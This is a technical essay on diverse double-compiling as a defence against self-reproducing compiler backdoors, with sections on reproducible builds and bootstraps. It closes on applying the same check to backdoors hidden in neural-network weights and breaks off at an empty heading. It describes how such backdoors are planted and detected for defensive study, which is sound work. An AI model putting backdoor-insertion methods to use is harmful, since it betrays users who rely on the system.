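When the parent's source code differs from that of the compiler under test, somebody has to review both. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts a self-perpetuating backdoor into the source code of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3. If version 2 compiles version 3, the executable of version 3 will contain the backdoor even though its source code is clean. If a tester then runs DDC on version 3 with version 2 as the parent, the trusted compiler translates version 2's source code, backdoor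 included, so stage1 inserts the backdoor into stage2 and the files match. This doesn't contradict the main proof, because sP no longer describes a compiler that translates sA accurately. But a tester who read only version 3's source code would draw the wrong conclusion. If the supplier had compiled version 3 with itself, the test would have used only version 3's source code and would have exposed the backdoor.

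A mismatch proves that at least one of the assumptions behind the honest-build proof is false, but not which one. The compiler under test may be corrupt, or the trusted compiler may be corrupt or have a defect that affects sP. The supplier's account of the build may be wrong, or the parent's output may vary. Even a cA that corresponds exactly to sA can fail if somebody added unused data to the end of the file or compiled sA with a different, honest compiler. So the tester has to find the cause before accusing anyone, and in Wheeler's trials this was often the hardest part.

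### The trial on tcc

Wheeler's first trial, which he reported in 2005, used the Tiny C Compiler, or tcc, a small compiler written by Fabrice Bellard. He compiled version 0.9.20 with GCC, then worked through 0.9.21 to 0.9.22, having each new version compile itself. The resulting 0.9.22 executable passed the regeneration check, but when he ran DDC on it with GCC as the trusted compiler, the files didn't match.

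After much effort he found two causes. One was a real defect in tcc, which concerned the way it stored small negative numbers. An x86 instruction can hold a number between −128 and 127 in one byte, while larger numbers take four. To decide which form to use, tcc cut the number down to one byte, expanded it to four again and checked whether it had changed. For −36, the steps should go like this (in hexadecimal, with the lowest byte first):

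```
original number            dc ff ff ff
cut down to one byte       dc
expanded correctly         dc ff ff ff    unchanged, so use the short form
expanded by faulty code    dc 00 00 00    changed, so use the long form
```

The source code for this test was correct, but tcc 0.9.22 compiled it wrongly, leaving out the step that restores the minus sign. A copy of tcc compiled by GCC expanded the number correctly and wrote three-byte instructions, while a copy compiled by tcc wrote six-byte instructions with the same effect. In DDC, GCC compiled stage1, so stage2 contained the short form. The executable under test contained the long form because tcc had compiled its parent.

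This violates the assumption that the grandparent translated the parent's source code accurately. The regeneration check couldn't reveal the defect, because a faulty copy of tcc reproduces the long form every time, much as a corrupted compiler reproduces its attack. The defect was also hard to notice in ordinary use, since the only harm in tcc's own code was a few wasted bytes. After tracking it down, Wheeler found that it was already on the to-do list of Bellard's project.

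The other cause was nondeterministic output. The compiler used ten bytes to represent a certain kind of decimal number but set aside twelve, and the last two kept whatever had already been in memory. For the number zero, the copy of tcc that GCC had compiled wrote eleven zero bytes followed by the byte c9, while the copy that tcc had compiled wrote twelve zero bytes. No program used the extra bytes, but they made the files differ.

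Wheeler changed tcc's source code slightly to avoid both problems, and DDC then reproduced the compiler and its supporting library exactly. He handled the unmodified version by treating it as the successor to the modified one. Their source code differed by only a few lines, which he could inspect for malicious code. He then recompiled several times until the output stopped changing, which gave him the correct executable for unmodified tcc.

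GCC was both the trusted compiler and the compiler that had started the chain of tcc versions. If GCC had carried an attack on tcc, both sides of the comparison could have inherited it. So this trial shows that the procedure works and detects tiny differences, but it offers almost no independent evidence that tcc was clean.

### A small Lisp compiler and its malicious version

For the dissertation, Wheeler wanted to see DDC catch a real trusting-trust attack. The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had already written two compilers for a small Lisp language, one correct and one malicious. Both compiled a factorial program into exactly the same code, and both could regenerate themselves from the correct compiler's source code. But when they compiled a miniature login program, the correct compiler's version returned "This is the correct login", while the malicious compiler's version returned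 "This is the incorrect login".

Wheeler adapted the compilers to Common Lisp, a widely available version of the language, and used clisp, an existing Common Lisp system, as the trusted compiler. The stage2 executable was identical to the correct compiler's executable and different from the malicious one's. A line-by-line comparison showed a block of more than 260 extra lines in the malicious executable, including stored copies of the login program and of the compiler's own source code. Wheeler remarks that this immediately revealed the attack, since no compiler should check for a login program and treat it differently.

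The comparison was unusually easy to read because Goerigk's compilers produce instructions as lists of words, not raw machine code. The attack was also very fragile, because the malicious compiler recognises its own clean source code by checking whether its input equals a stored copy, so almost any change to that source would have defeated it. Neither point weakens the result for detection, since DDC would flag a subtler attack just as reliably, provided the trusted compiler did not share it. But it would be much harder to decide whether malice caused a mismatch in an industrial compiler.

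### GCC

Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to check the GCC executables that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. Even with help from a developer at Red Hat, a company closely involved with Fedora, they couldn't reproduce the files, because the Fedora project hadn't recorded everything used to build them. Some of the builds relied on software that Fedora didn't distribute.

Wheeler therefore built a new executable for the trial and kept full records. He settled on GCC 3.0.4 because his trusted compiler, Intel's C compiler (icc) 11.0, couldn't readily compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2, and Fedora's own copy of GCC couldn't compile GCC 3.1.1. He limited the trial to GCC's C compiler, excluding the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system.

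The first results didn't match, this time because of how GCC was built rather than how the compiler translated the code. GCC's executable contained the name of the directory in which it was built, so both builds had to use the same name. An old command in the build instructions no longer worked on a modern system unless the tester changed a setting. The hardest problem involved libiberty, a library of basic routines. The build reused the copy of libiberty from the first stage, although according to GCC's documentation each stage recompiled the whole compiler. The file was newer than its source code, so the build program treated it as up to date. Each finished executable therefore contained code from two compilers. Fedora's copy of GCC had compiled libiberty in the ordinary build, and icc had compiled it in DDC, so the files differed.

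Stage2 did not meet its definition in the proofs because stage1 hadn't compiled all of it. Wheeler changed the build instructions to force a complete rebuild in both processes. DDC then reproduced the GCC executable bit for bit.

This trial was good evidence that DDC could handle a large compiler in everyday use, but not that the copies of GCC on other people's computers were clean, because Wheeler had built the compiler under test himself, starting from Fedora's unchecked executable. He thought icc was reasonably trustworthy for the purpose, since a different company produced it and it was unlikely to share much source code with GCC, but the trial would have shown that DDC works at this scale even if icc had not been trustworthy. The first use of DDC by other people that Wheeler knows of, on the C compiler of GNU Mes, came years later.

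## How independent the second tool must be

Diverse double-compiling is convincing only if the two compilers are unlikely to share a fault. One of Wheeler's examiners, Jeff Offutt, asked how the technique related to N-version programming, a way of making software reliable that had run into the problem of shared faults. Another examiner, Paul Ammann, had taken part in the experiment that revealed this problem.

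In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978.

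### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption. By then, engineers were already relying on it. For example, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used another pair for signals around Gothenburg.

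Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar points against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. The experimenters then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

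Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and two of those inputs defeated eight programs at once. To work out how many coincidences to expect by chance, let *p1* to *p27* be the programs' individual failure rates, *n* the number of inputs and *K* the number of coincidences:

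```
P0    = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) ... (1 − p27)              no program fails
P1    = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + ... + p27/(1 − p27)]    exactly one fails
Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1                                 two or more fail

z     = (K − n × Pmore) / √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore))
```

By Shape of Code's calculation, independence predicts about 127 coincidences. The actual *z* value was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. For example, program 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs on which program 8, from Virginia, failed. Given how rarely each program failed, they would probably not have shared even one failure by chance.

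Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the faults found in the experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that survive are more likely to be shared. They also point out that their result comes from one small application, and that N-version programming may still be useful even if it is less reliable than the theory predicts.

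Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and run code (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification with 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main shared mistake was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in different programming languages.

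### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler replies that DDC is meant to detect a different kind of fault. Knight and Leveson's programmers were all trying to meet one specification, and some of them made the same mistakes. DDC is meant to catch a compiler that somebody deliberately wrote to translate most programs correctly and corrupt a chosen few. Nobody is likely to write such self-reproducing code by accident, let alone the same code in two compilers.

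The two methods also depend on very different numbers of inputs. The experiment used a million inputs, representing about twenty years of use, and a failure on any of them counted. In DDC, the only inputs that matter are the source code of the compiler under test and of its parent, so the trusted compiler may mistranslate any number of other programs.

This is a good answer for accidental faults. The standard for a coincidence is also much stricter in DDC than in the experiment. There, two programs failed together if both were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed, whereas two faulty compilers can defeat DDC only if their faults produce exactly the same file.

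The answer is weaker against deliberate corruption. Wheeler argues that the same malicious code is extremely unlikely to be in the trusted compiler "by definition", because justified confidence is part of what he means by "trusted", but the tester still has to find that justification. Having only one relevant pair of inputs does not protect against an attack either, and may help the attacker, who knows exactly which source code to recognise. So against an attacker, DDC depends on evidence that the same attack has not reached both compilers.

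Wheeler accepts that Knight and Leveson's result applies directly in one case, when two honest compilers mistranslate the source code in the same way. He expects this to be rare, because mature compilers pass large test suites and usually have to compile themselves. He also points to the tcc defect that DDC exposed, although DDC could expose it only because GCC did not share it. He adds that DDC is meant to detect attacks, not to prove that a compiler is correct.

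The objection is more serious when a tester repeats DDC with several trusted compilers and counts every match as new evidence. The people who used DDC to check the GNU Mes compiler first ran it on three operating systems with three versions of GCC, and they got the same file every time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it increased confidence only a little, because the checking systems were so similar. The objection is also more serious for tools that have to judge a wide range of inputs, as AI inspection tools do.

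### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose that two tools each miss 10% of the faults they are supposed to find. If their misses are independent, both tools miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose that half of each tool's misses come from one shared cause, such as a kind of fault that neither tool can detect. That cause defeats both tools in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each tool misses just enough to bring its own total up to 10%:

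```
missed through the shared cause      5%
missed by each tool in the rest      (10% − 5%) / 95%     ≈ 5.26%

missed by both of two tools          5% + 95% × (5.26%)²  ≈ 5.3%
missed by all of three tools         5% + 95% × (5.26%)³  ≈ 5.0%
```

The shared cause sets a floor that no number of similar tools can get below. Even a small overlap matters once there are several tools:

| Share of each tool's misses due to the shared cause | Missed by one tool | Missed by two | Missed by three | Floor |
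| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| One tenth | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Half | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5% |

A mediocre tool with a different weakness can therefore be more useful than another good tool of the same kind. In the bottom row, a third tool of the same kind reduces the misses from 5.3% to 5.0%. A tool that missed half of all faults, independently of the other two, would reduce them to about 2.6%.

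The experiment with coding agents shows the same pattern. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. But the other 5,452 groups failed on an average of about 416 inputs. None of them failed on more than 419, whereas the worst single program had failed on 10,469. Voting removed the faults that were peculiar to one program but left almost all the shared ones.

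In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models, none among the strongest of 2026, write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 27%. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

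These measurements were possible because the programs failed fairly often. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail together on one input in ten billion, and confirming that would take tens of billions of tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom. Compilers present a similar difficulty. Nobody has a large sample of trusting-trust attacks on which to measure how often two compilers miss the same one, so the tester has to base any argument for independence on where the compilers came from.

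### Sources of diversity

In principle, a tester could establish that the trusted compiler is clean by formally proving it correct, but this is difficult for compilers used in industry. Running DDC on the trusted compiler would also help, but it requires another trusted compiler, which the tester would then have to show is clean. Wheeler recommends using diversity to gain confidence with less effort, and describes four ways to achieve diversity.

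The most obvious way to make the trusted compiler independent is to choose a separate implementation, preferably one whose source code shares no ancestor with the suspect compiler's. Ideally, nobody ever used the suspect compiler to build any version of the trusted one, including the first, because the suspect could have inserted malicious code into it. Wheeler's argument for checking GCC with Intel's compiler was partly that GCC's licence would have made it a serious copyright infringement for Intel to include much of GCC's code in a proprietary product. An attacker would therefore have had to write substantially different malicious code for each compiler.

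Age can also provide diversity. A compiler much older than the suspect one is unlikely to contain a trigger that recognises it. Using a newer compiler to check an older one gives less confidence, since the newer one could contain triggers for many older compilers. The tester also has to confirm the old compiler's age, for example by using the original disks or by comparing copies kept by different people. An early version of the suspect compiler is a weaker choice, because it may already contain the attack.

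Running the test on a different processor and operating system protects against malicious code in the compiler's environment rather than in the compiler itself. An emulator, a program that imitates another kind of computer, gives some of the same benefit. An attacker would struggle to prepare for an emulator that the tester wrote for the test.

Finally, the tester can alter the source code before giving it to the trusted compiler, by renaming variables, reordering statements whose order doesn't matter, or translating it all into another language. Small changes would have defeated Thompson's backdoor. The resulting compiler still behaves as the original source code specifies, and can compile the unaltered source code in the next step of DDC. If the changes are extensive enough to disable every trigger, even the suspect compiler might serve as the trusted one.

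### Choosing the second compiler after the attack

To defeat DDC, an attacker has to make one of its assumptions false. An attacker who controls the test could wait for it to finish and then replace the result with a copy of the suspect compiler. If the tester protects the test machine, Wheeler thinks one of the attacker's best options is to put the same attack into the trusted compiler.

The attacker has to corrupt the second compiler before the test, often without knowing which one the tester will use, and the tester may not have decided yet. To be safe, the attacker would have to corrupt every plausible candidate and make each one recognise all the others, because testers may use any of them to check any other. With five candidates, the attacker would need five corrupted compilers, each with triggers for all five.

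The tester is safer choosing a compiler at random after the attack than announcing the choice beforehand. Suppose that ten compilers are suitable and an attacker has the resources to corrupt three of them. If the tester announces the choice in advance, the attacker can include that compiler among the three. If the tester chooses at random after the attack, the attacker escapes detection 30% of the time. The chance falls to about 7% if the tester uses two different compilers and to less than 1% with three. The tester could also write a new compiler, or use one whose existence is secret. To be sure of escaping detection, the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the tester might use, which reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness.

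Much of the advantage disappears if the choice is easy to predict. If nearly everyone checks compilers with GCC, an attacker can concentrate on GCC. The ten compilers in the example may also be less independent than they look if their developers first built several of them with the same older compiler.

Choosing the second tool late does not protect against honest mistakes, because such mistakes don't depend on anyone predicting the choice. Picking three of Knight and Leveson's programs at random after the students had finished would not have made their failures independent.

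### A processor from the 1970s

Arms-control researchers have used the same idea. A future treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. Radiation measurements can confirm this, but they also reveal secrets about the design, so researchers have tried to build devices that measure the radiation and display only a pass or a fail. The country being inspected, called the host, has to be sure that the device does not leak those secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not rigged it.

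The host is the last to hold the device before the measurement, which creates a problem for the inspectors. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) includes a warning that a host in full control could build "a machine that always gives you a green light". *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) quotes a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at an American laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

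*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype inspection device built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Kütt and Glaser argue that such limited hardware leaves very little room for a hidden switch. They also consider it implausible that anyone making the chip forty years ago built in a flaw that could defeat an inspection device that had not yet been designed. This diversity in time works for the same reason as using an old compiler in DDC.

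The prototype counts gamma rays in twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a reference object. If *M* is the count in one range for the object under inspection and *T* is the reference count, the program adds up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over the twelve ranges and fails the object if the total is too high. In tests, the reference object was a source of cobalt-60, and the false object was the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby. The device measured each 150 times and clearly told them apart. A measurement would take two or three minutes at the radiation levels the researchers expect in a real inspection.

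The tests show that a very simple computer can do the job, but they didn't include anyone trying to cheat. The argument from age also covers only the old parts. Kütt and Glaser had to design two new circuit boards, one to supply the detector with high voltage and one to turn its signals into numbers, and they wrote about 4,000 bytes of new software. They published the designs, but inspectors would still have to check that the actual boards matched them. Even the processor might not be old, because a manufacturer still produces the 6502. Inspectors might be able to use X-ray microscopy to compare a chip with the 6502's unusually well-documented circuit, or they might find a way to confirm the chip's age. Kütt and Glaser left both checks to future work.

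## Reproducible builds and small auditable starting points, 2013 to 2026

Wheeler wanted to check Fedora's copies of GCC with DDC, but he never ran it because he couldn't rebuild the files that Fedora had shipped. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code and the same tools gets exactly the same files. Wheeler calls this a precondition for DDC, and in 2009 very little published software met it. In about 2013, programmers began a serious effort to make more software reproducible. Others tried to make the unread executables at the start of every chain of compilers small enough for a person to read.

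### Builds that give the same bits

The same source code can produce different builds. Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, lists timestamps, user and machine details, and randomness among the causes, and singles out timestamps. The usual fix for timestamps is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a date as a fixed number of seconds since the start of 1970. GCC, Clang and other tools write that date into their output instead of the current one.

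Other causes are specific to one program. The developers of SBCL, a Lisp compiler, found that different Lisp systems return the members of a set in different orders, so they had to sort every such result. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, maintains diffoscope, a tool that locates the differences between two files. The project also has a file system that deliberately behaves erratically to expose hidden variation.

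Reproducible builds are meant to expose tampering during a build. In the 2015 XcodeGhost attack, attackers persuaded iPhone app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software, that added malicious code to whatever they built. The security company FireEye estimated that the attack reached over 4,000 apps. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, a program called SUNSPOT waited on the company's build machine for the compiler to start and then altered a source file. In both cases, someone who rebuilt the product with clean tools and compared the files could have found the difference.

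Neither attack reproduced itself, so a genuine copy of Xcode or a clean build machine was enough to end it. Most known attacks on build tools do not reproduce themselves either. Wheeler reports one programmer's story of a computing centre where a former student had altered the compiler to reinsert its own backdoor, but that is a single recollection. The small number of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a competent self-reproducing attack would be the hardest kind to discover.

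### Where the effort stands in 2026

Debian, a long-established version of Linux, made reproducibility compulsory in May 2026. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that its software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and also blocks existing packages that get worse. Other collections of software are a long way behind:

| Software | Share that came out bit-for-bit identical |
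| --- | --- |
| Packages for the next Debian release | 95.4% |
| Packages for Nix, another Linux system | over 90% |
| Android apps from F-Droid, all reproducible when published | about 78% |
| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |
| Docker images that could be built at all | 2.7%, or 21.3% after changes to the build settings |

The Debian figure comes from Reproducible Builds' tests, which in June 2026 found 36,485 reproducible packages and 1,256 that built but came out different. The Nix and Docker figures are from studies that Reproducible Builds summarised in February 2026, and the other two are from its July report. The figures measure rather different things. The F-Droid study, for instance, tested whether 18,904 app versions that had once been reproducible could be rebuilt. It found that 83% could, and 94% of those were still identical. Most of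 the failures happened because software that the build needed was no longer available.

The Debian tests build each package twice under different conditions to test whether the build instructions give the same result each time. They can't show that Debian's official build machines haven't been compromised, because they don't check the files those machines produced. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the official files. According to the project's May 2026 report, reposted by Reproducible Builds, only this version of the technique can reveal a compromised build system.

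Cannon (2026) notes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python has no defined way to do a reproducible build. The researchers who measured the Python packages therefore wrote a program that discounts harmless differences. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of those from the two tools as equivalent. Wheeler regards looser matching of this kind as a useful fallback when developers won't make their builds reproducible. But somebody has to decide which differences are harmless, a judgement that bit-for-bit comparison doesn't require.

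### A matching rebuild with a corrupt tool

Reproducible builds don't protect against a corrupt tool that every builder shares. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, demonstrated this on NixOS, the Linux system built from the Nix packages and so one of the most reproducible in the table. They tampered with `strip`, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished executables, and left the compiler unchanged. A single altered copy among the executables from which the NixOS build starts passed the alteration to every later copy of `strip`, even though those were built from clean source code, and to nearly everything else.

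In a complete graphical installer, 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that the researchers could run from the command line carried a harmless marker. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips `strip`. Every package still built, and the system passed its functional tests. Anyone who rebuilt it from the same starting executables would have got bit-for-bit identical corrupted files.

Malka and colleagues say that DDC would miss this attack too, because the tampered `strip` would be on both sides of the comparison. That is true if the tester changes only the compiler. But Wheeler's assumptions already require the other programs in the test to be trustworthy, and a tester who also replaced `strip` should get a mismatch. The experiment does show that "the compiler" in DDC has to mean every program that writes to an executable before it reaches the user.

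### GNU Mes, the first public use of DDC by others

Wheeler knows of no public use of DDC by anyone else until ten years after his dissertation, when it was applied to GNU Mes, a small C compiler combined with a Scheme interpreter. Its developers intend it as a starting point for building everything else, so an attack on its executable could spread to a whole operating system.

At a meeting in Marrakesh in December 2019, people from three Linux projects, GNU Guix, Nix and Debian, each compiled the Mes C compiler with a different major version of GCC. They then used the resulting compilers to compile Mes again. According to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019), all three got the same file, and later work with tcc instead of GCC produced it too. Reproducible Builds published the file's hash so that others could check their own copies.

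Wheeler (2020), in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!*, pointed out that the compilers were not very diverse. The three versions of GCC share most of their history, and the three systems all used the Linux kernel and glibc, the standard C library, though in different versions. An attack that had been in GCC for long enough could have been in all three versions, so the first three results are closer to one check than to three. The run with tcc may be stronger evidence, but Wheeler found the details sketchy, and its value depends partly on which compiler had built that copy of tcc. The participants planned to add Clang and Microsoft's C compiler, which would be a much better test.

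### A seed of 357 bytes

DDC checks an executable that is too large to read, and the alternative is to start from one small enough to read. Debian's *BOOTSTRAP* file for Mes compares the usual way of building a compiler to a "recipe for yogurt: add yogurt to milk". The executables that must exist before anything else can be built are called the seed, and in Guix they once totalled about 250 MiB.

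Janneke Nieuwenhuizen and Ludovic Courtès (2023), in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, announced that Guix could now build more than 22,000 packages from a seed program of 357 bytes. The program, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. One line of its source code is `58 # POP_EAX`, where 58 is the byte itself and the rest is a note on the processor instruction it stands for. Since the source code and the executable differ only in notation, a patient person can check one against the other by hand, and there is no translation step in which to hide anything. The rest is a ladder, on which each tool builds the next from source code:

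```
hex0                   pairs of digits become bytes
hex1, hex2, M0, M1     slightly more convenient notations
M2-Planet              compiles a simple subset of C
GNU Mes                interprets Scheme, and compiles C
tcc                    a small but fairly complete C compiler
GCC 2.95.3, 4.9.4      old versions of GCC, which build newer ones
```

In 2013, GCC's developers began requiring a C++ compiler to build GCC, starting with version 4.8. Nothing on the lower rungs of the ladder can compile C++, so the ladder has to go through older versions of GCC.

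A user has to trust more than the 357 bytes. Guix runs the first steps with a ready-made copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, which takes up about 25 MiB, roughly 73,000 times the size of the seed. A Linux kernel also has to be running already. Nieuwenhuizen and Courtès acknowledge both dependencies, and Wheeler mentions a project called builder-hex0 that addresses the second by building a minimal kernel from hexadecimal code. Zakaria (2026) met a similar obstacle when he built a C++ toolchain from the same seed in Bazel, a build system that originated at Google. Bazel required a shell, the program that runs typed commands and scripts, and none of the tools he had built could serve as one.

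### Starting from a shell

A build that already needs a shell can use it as the starting point. Huberdeau's master's thesis, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (January 2026), does this with a compiler called pnut. One version of pnut translates C into a readable shell script. Since pnut is itself written in C, it can translate itself, which produces a C compiler that is a readable shell script. That script builds a fuller version of pnut that produces executables. The fuller version then builds tcc, which builds GCC.

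A shell is far larger than 357 bytes, so nobody will read its executable. Huberdeau relies on diversity instead. Bash, ksh, dash and zsh are separate programs that should all run the same script with the same result, so a tester can compare their output, as in DDC. NLnet, the foundation that supports the work, adds in its project description, *Pnut*, that there are fewer steps and that the seed isn't tied to one type of processor. So far, though, the executables pnut produces run only on x86 machines. In February 2026 Huberdeau was still packaging the route from the shell to tcc so that other people could reproduce it.

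A participant in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) objected that all known shells of this kind are themselves written in C, so the process still depends on a C compiler. This is correct, and if GCC compiled all four shells, a single corrupted GCC could have compromised them all. But such an attack would be remarkable, because the compiler would have had to recognise the source code of each shell and plant something in it that recognises pnut's script, which didn't exist until recently. A copy of bash from an old installation disk would probably be safe for the same reason that an old compiler is.

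### Verified compilers

Someone who reads a compiler's source code can still miss a mistake in it, however they obtained the executable. A verified compiler comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its output always does what the input specifies. The best-known example is Xavier Leroy's CompCert, which compiles C for PowerPC and other processors. An earlier project, Vlisp, verified an implementation of Scheme.

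Such a proof establishes more than a match in DDC, which shows only that one executable agrees with its source code. The proof also covers every program that the compiler will ever translate. But the proof for CompCert is about the compiler as written in the language of the proof checker, Coq. To run the compiler, somebody has to turn it into an executable with the OCaml compiler, and a corrupted OCaml compiler could add a backdoor that the proof does not cover. So verification and DDC complement each other. Malka and colleagues mention Camlboot, a project that closes part of this gap by rebuilding OCaml's tools from source code and checking the result by diverse compilation.

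| Remedy | What a sceptic can check | What the sceptic still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducible builds | Independent builders get the same file | Every tool that the builders share |
| DDC | A compiler's executable matches its source code | That no matching attack is in the second compiler or the other tools |
| Full-source bootstrap | The seed, and all the source code above it | The Guile driver and the running kernel |
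| Shell toolchain | The script, and all the source code above it | At least one shell, and the running kernel |
| Verified compiler | A proof that translation preserves behaviour | The proof checker, the formal descriptions of the language and the processor, and the tools that made the executable |

All five also depend on the hardware. Wheeler thinks DDC could in principle work for chips, but it is hard to test whether two chips are equal, and the companies that license parts of a chip's design often forbid the manufacturer to know what those parts contain. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a single employee at a chip factory could plant a backdoor using as little as one extra logic gate. A partial answer is to build the processor out of a reprogrammable chip, whose maker can't know what it will be used for. Gabriel Somlo did this with a complete Linux computer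 that could rebuild its own software. In 2020 it ran at about 65 MHz, much slower than an ordinary PC.

### Compilers written by AI

Writing a second compiler used to be the least practical of Wheeler's suggestions. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote one from scratch for about $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust and could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the code, was generally impressed, and concluded that AI is taking over the work of rewriting and translating software. Models have improved a lot since then, so a similar compiler presumably costs less now.

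AI systems have also made machine-checked proofs about software much easier to produce. It hardly matters who wrote such a proof, because the proof checker verifies every step, though a person still has to confirm that the theorem states the intended property. A compiler without a proof doesn't get this step-by-step check, so its origin matters more.

The low price helps DDC mainly because a tester can now commission a new compiler after the suspect executable has come out. An unintentional mistake in that compiler will nearly always cause a false alarm rather than a false match. But a C compiler can't compile a recent GCC, which is written in C++, so the tester would have to compile an older version first. The tester would also need Rust's compiler to build Carlini's, and an attack could still enter at that step.

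I doubt that ten such compilers from the same model are a much better check than two or three.

Nogueira and colleagues found that voting helped least when one model had written all the programs, and Ron and colleagues found shared mistakes even among models from different companies. Those experiments concerned accidental faults in small programs, and compilers may behave differently, but they provide no evidence that asking the same model for a second program makes it independent of the first.

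The compilers could still be very different from GCC, which is what a single DDC check needs. An attack hidden in GCC's executable years ago won't appear in Claude's compiler by coincidence. But if the compiler under test also came from Claude, or if whoever corrupted GCC could also tamper with the model, the tester would do better with one compiler from another company's model, or an old one written by people, than with nine more from Claude.

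## Retraining a neural network as a check on it, from 2022

Itay Yona's post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* applies Thompson's argument to neural networks. Yona argues that a network executes code, even though it looks like tables of numbers, so anyone who can write to its weights can add a backdoor, such as one that treats specially crafted inputs differently. This would be true even of an AI system whose developers had succeeded in making it friendly to people.

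A corrupted compiler can tamper with the disassembler, but Yona expects that, for the foreseeable future, no advanced AI system will be able to hide its weights from a defender in this way. That seems right, because the weights are stored in an ordinary file that many unrelated programs can read. It is a little less certain when a model helps write the software used to study it. But a defender can see all the billions of weights without understanding what they do. DDC avoids a similar difficulty with executables by checking where the file came from, and a defender might try the same with weights.

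### Matching the parts of DDC to training

| Diverse double-compiling | Counterpart for a neural network |
| --- | --- |
| Source code | Training data, training code and random seed |
| Parent compiler | The software and hardware that carry out the training |
| Executable under test | The finished weights |
| Trusted compiler | A second, independent training system |
| Stage1 | The weights that the second system produces |
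| Stage2 | None |

The random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If training starts from an existing model, as in fine-tuning, that model's weights are also part of the source, and nobody can read them the way people read source code.

The main problem is that retraining has no equivalent of DDC's second stage, which uses stage1 as a compiler and so removes the trusted compiler's code style from the result. A network's weights can't be used this way because they don't turn training data into new weights. A language model can write training code, or text for training its successor, but the training software still computes the successor's weights.

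So any difference between the two training systems stays in the result. The tester has to require two independent systems to produce identical files at the first attempt, which DDC never requires.

### Getting the same weights twice

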